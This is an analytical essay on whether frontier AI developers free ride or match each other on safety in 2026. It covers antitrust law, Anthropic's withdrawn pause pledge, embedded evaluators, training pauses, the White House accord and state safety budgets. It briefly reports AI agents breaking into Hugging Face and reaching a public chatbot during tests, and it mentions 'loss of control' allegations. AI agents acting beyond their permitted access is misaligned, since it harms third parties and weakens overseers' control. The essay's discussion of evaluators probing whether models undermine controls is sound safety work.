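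A safety motive may not be a defence under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on competitive bidding that engineers had defended as protecting the public from unsafe structures. The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984 treats joint research more leniently. Courts weigh the research's benefits against its effects on competition, and partners that notify the authorities no longer risk triple damages.

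The suspicion has some basis. In 1969, the US Justice Department accused the big car makers of using a technology-sharing agreement to avoid competing on pollution controls, and the car makers settled the case. AI companies could likewise use an agreement on common safety standards to keep those standards low.

The law is therefore a bigger obstacle to companies acting together to address the race than to their sharing the cost of research. A government rule would avoid much of the problem, since companies would be obeying the state instead of making a deal with each other.

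### Anthropic gives up its pause pledge

In the 2023 first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause developing more powerful models if its safeguards were inadequate. Nobody else could enforce the promise. Anthropic dropped it in February 2026, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development.

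This is the reasoning of a player in a stag hunt who doubts that the others will cooperate. It also fits a prisoner's dilemma, in which Anthropic would want to continue even if its rivals paused. The February decision cannot show which game Anthropic thought it was playing, because no rival had offered to pause in return. A company that found its promise too burdensome could also give the same reason.

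### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in an essay that developers give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check that a company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine its training as well as its finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this before any rival had agreed. On the day the essay appeared, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to do the same.

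Anthropic announced in October that it had begun giving the AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal tools broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can publish without prior approval, though Anthropic can remove some material, such as customer data and certain details of how its models work. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators.

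OpenAI followed in November with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their access is narrower. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says a team of six will spend four months inside OpenAI with "scoped rules of access". They will study whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. METR will look at alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards), according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but it will also publish its findings.

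In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had fired, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise". He may have had reason to be harsh, but Apollo's own account of its access supports the main complaint. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

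Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but concludes that it does not meet Altman's commitment. The conditional cooperators in the Zurich experiment similarly gave slightly less than the others did, but a single imperfect match between two companies is too little evidence to establish the same pattern among developers.

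### What an evaluator can tell a rival

An embedded evaluator like the one Fudenberg and Koh suggest could confirm that a company has kept to its pace without telling competitors how its models work. *METR's Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* shows how difficult this is in practice.

METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. For this assessment, Anthropic could remove anything that was not already public, which went beyond the limited redactions it had announced in October.

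Rivals therefore see METR's judgement but little of the evidence behind it. That may be enough if they trust METR, which also works inside OpenAI. But both METR and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to interpret much of the material. An evaluator can probably detect an undeclared training run more easily than it can measure how fast a company's research is advancing.

OpenAI has tried to make progress visible by publishing its models' perplexity over time. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower values mean better predictions. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that the values come from OpenAI's internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that they are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements from having a model reason in steps.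 As a result, a company could stay within a perplexity limit and still build a much more capable system.

### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking skills. OpenAI paused some of its frontier training in August. Anthropic at first saw no need to do the same, but at the end of that month it announced it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some riskier training for several weeks.

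OpenAI paused again in September after further incidents, including one in which an agent reached a public chatbot during a training task. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* describes a pause in the training and evaluation of the company's most capable models "at a real competitive cost". It adds that the company made such decisions without knowing whether other developers followed comparable standards.

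Anthropic then delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said no specific incident caused the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. He called six weeks "substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Gan's model roughly estimates that, in its main scenario, a developer that fell six weeks behind two rivals would lose almost 4 percent of what it had at stake, nearly all of it through worse odds of winning. Anthropic probably lost less, since it continued small-scale research. The Bulgarian news article *Страх от загуба на контрол* reports that Anthropic had also released new frontier models earlier in November.

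Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading on 19 November, closed 15.9 percent higher on the day of the announcement. This suggests that investors did not see the delay as a serious loss, but they also had other news to react to in the same essay. It described how Anthropic was using its own AI to replace software it had bought from others, and the shares of several software companies fell.

The delay is also small compared with the recent acceleration. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, a year that included a six-week halt in all progress would still bring nearly 1.8 times as much improvement as a full year at the earlier speed.

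Anthropic is testing a second restriction on itself. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make the next one more capable. Safety and security research can continue. Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days, roughly four to six times as long. A shorter voluntary wait is to be expected if a company loses ground by waiting alone, although 14 days may also just be a sensible length for a first trial.

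### An accord with deadlines

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Donald Trump. They were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control: a company monitors its own models, an internal team checks that monitoring, an outside auditor or evaluator checks both, and an independent committee of the board oversees the rest. Mascellino also notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements.

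The accord names no common auditor and no single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies are to meet regularly to develop standards, but each chooses its own auditor and tests, so two companies could both comply while one checked its models much less thoroughly than the other. This freedom probably made it easier for all six to sign, but it also means that rivals learn little from a signature about how much a company will do.

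In December, the companies and the government added deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that each company agreed to form its internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have their board committees review compliance by the same date. The deadlines make it easier to see which companies have done nothing, though the accord sets no penalty for missing them.

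The table shows the status of each step in early December 2026. No outside body could compel a company to take any of these steps, although a company that misled customers or investors about its conduct could be sued.

| Step | Who moved | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Pledge to pause without adequate safeguards | Anthropic alone | Withdrawn in February |
| Training pauses in August and September | OpenAI twice and Anthropic once, after incidents | Carried out, by the companies' own accounts |
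| Employee-like access for evaluators | Anthropic first | Started in October |
| The same access at OpenAI | OpenAI, in answer to Anthropic | Started in November, with narrower access |
| White House accord | Six companies together | First deadline on 31 December |
| Delay of the next model | Anthropic alone | Continues until at least January |

Companies have kept most of the promises they could fulfil immediately and at limited cost. The two promises that failed, OpenAI's on computing power and Anthropic's on pausing, had to be kept for years, and keeping them probably became more expensive as competition grew. Both companies made these promises before they knew what keeping them would cost, though two cases are not enough to establish a rule.

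### What states pay

The United Kingdom appears to pay the most among states with published budgets for a national AI safety institute. It started with £100 million in 2023, and its AI Security Institute later reported funding of £66 million a year. Canada promised its institute C$50 million over five years, or C$10 million a year. The US Congress provided $10 million for the American institute in 2024. These figures come from different years and cover different work, but the gap is too large for those differences to explain.

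Olson's theory suggests the opposite order. The United States has the largest economy of the three and is home to most of the leading developers, so it should have the most reason to pay. One explanation is that Britain, which hosted the first international summit on AI safety in 2023, sought influence through safety. Britain also has less to gain from a race that American companies are likely to win. But the comparison may understate American spending, because defence and intelligence agencies also work on AI security and their spending is not included in the institute's budget.

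All these sums are small compared with the industry's resources. Anthropic's share sale in November raised $81 billion, roughly 900 times the British institute's annual funding.

States also pool some of their work. In November 2024, nine countries and the European Union launched an international network of safety institutes, which runs joint tests of AI models. At the launch, governments and private funders announced more than $11 million for research on the risks of AI-generated content. Each member still pays for its own institute, but a country with a small one can use tests that Britain has developed.

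The Alignment Project, a research fund led by the British institute, combines public and private money. It began in July 2025 with £15 million and had grown to £27 million by February 2026. OpenAI promised £5.6 million of that, about a fifth. Other supporters include Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon's cloud computing business, Schmidt Sciences and the Canadian institute, some of which provide computing power or expertise. The fund pays for published research on keeping AI systems under control, which comes close to a pure public good. OpenAI's contribution is therefore a clearer example of paying for others' safety than its monitoring of its own agents, though the contribution also earns OpenAI goodwill with a government that tests its models.

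Cooperation between the United States and China has so far been limited to communication. In September 2026, the two governments agreed on a dialogue about advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Amodei (2026) welcomes the agreement in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The channel could stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it doesn't commit either state to spend anything on safety or to delay a training run. It therefore offers no evidence yet about whether either would hold back if the other did.

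### Matching, or a shared reaction to events

OpenAI and Anthropic both became more cautious in the second half of 2026. This may have been conditional cooperation, or each company could have been responding to the Hugging Face attack regardless of what the other did. The two main reasons Amodei gives for wanting to slow down are the attack and AI's growing role in building its own successors.

The promise about evaluators is the best evidence that one company responded to the other. Altman offered the same measure as Amodei, with the same kind of access, on the same day. The attack alone would not explain such a close match. The White House accord cannot explain the promise either, because the companies signed the accord more than two weeks later.

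The accord may explain what OpenAI did next. It calls only for an outside auditor or evaluator, and OpenAI says its November programme supports its commitments under the accord. A company that wanted to satisfy the accord at the lowest cost would have had little reason to offer full employee-like access.

Liability is another possible cause. California sued OpenAI in the same week that the company announced the programme, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The filing itself is an unlikely cause, because OpenAI could hardly have arranged agreements with four organisations in a few days, but the prospect of a lawsuit could have influenced the company for months. So could the prospect of stricter laws, which companies could expect because the Democrats were due to take control of Congress in January 2027.

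Amodei's own explanation is reputation. He writes that many recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, and that he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become "much more interested" in the practice. If safety attracts staff this way, developers have less reason to free ride. But Amodei runs the company that benefits from this account, and he doesn't say how many recruits were involved or how many practices rivals adopted.

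Anthropic's delay in November is a better test of whether developers match each other's delays than the pauses in August and September, because Amodei says that no incident prompted it. OpenAI's leaders responded within hours by proposing common limits on how capable AI should become, but they did not announce a new delay. OpenAI had already paused in September, so it could reasonably see Anthropic as catching up.

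With so few companies to compare, there is no way to tell how long OpenAI would have paused if Anthropic had continued at full speed, or what Anthropic would have done if it had not been preparing a share sale. The record also overrepresents restraint that companies want to publicise. A developer can shorten its safety testing without announcing it, and one that says little may be spending more on safety than its rivals.

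Even complete accounts would not show whether developers are free riding, because nobody knows how much safety spending would be best for all of them. If several companies published accounts in the same format, readers could at least see whether one company's safety spending falls after a rival's rises, as expected under free riding, or rises too, as expected under conditional cooperation. The companies would also have to report their capability spending, because a safety budget can grow while its share of total spending falls.
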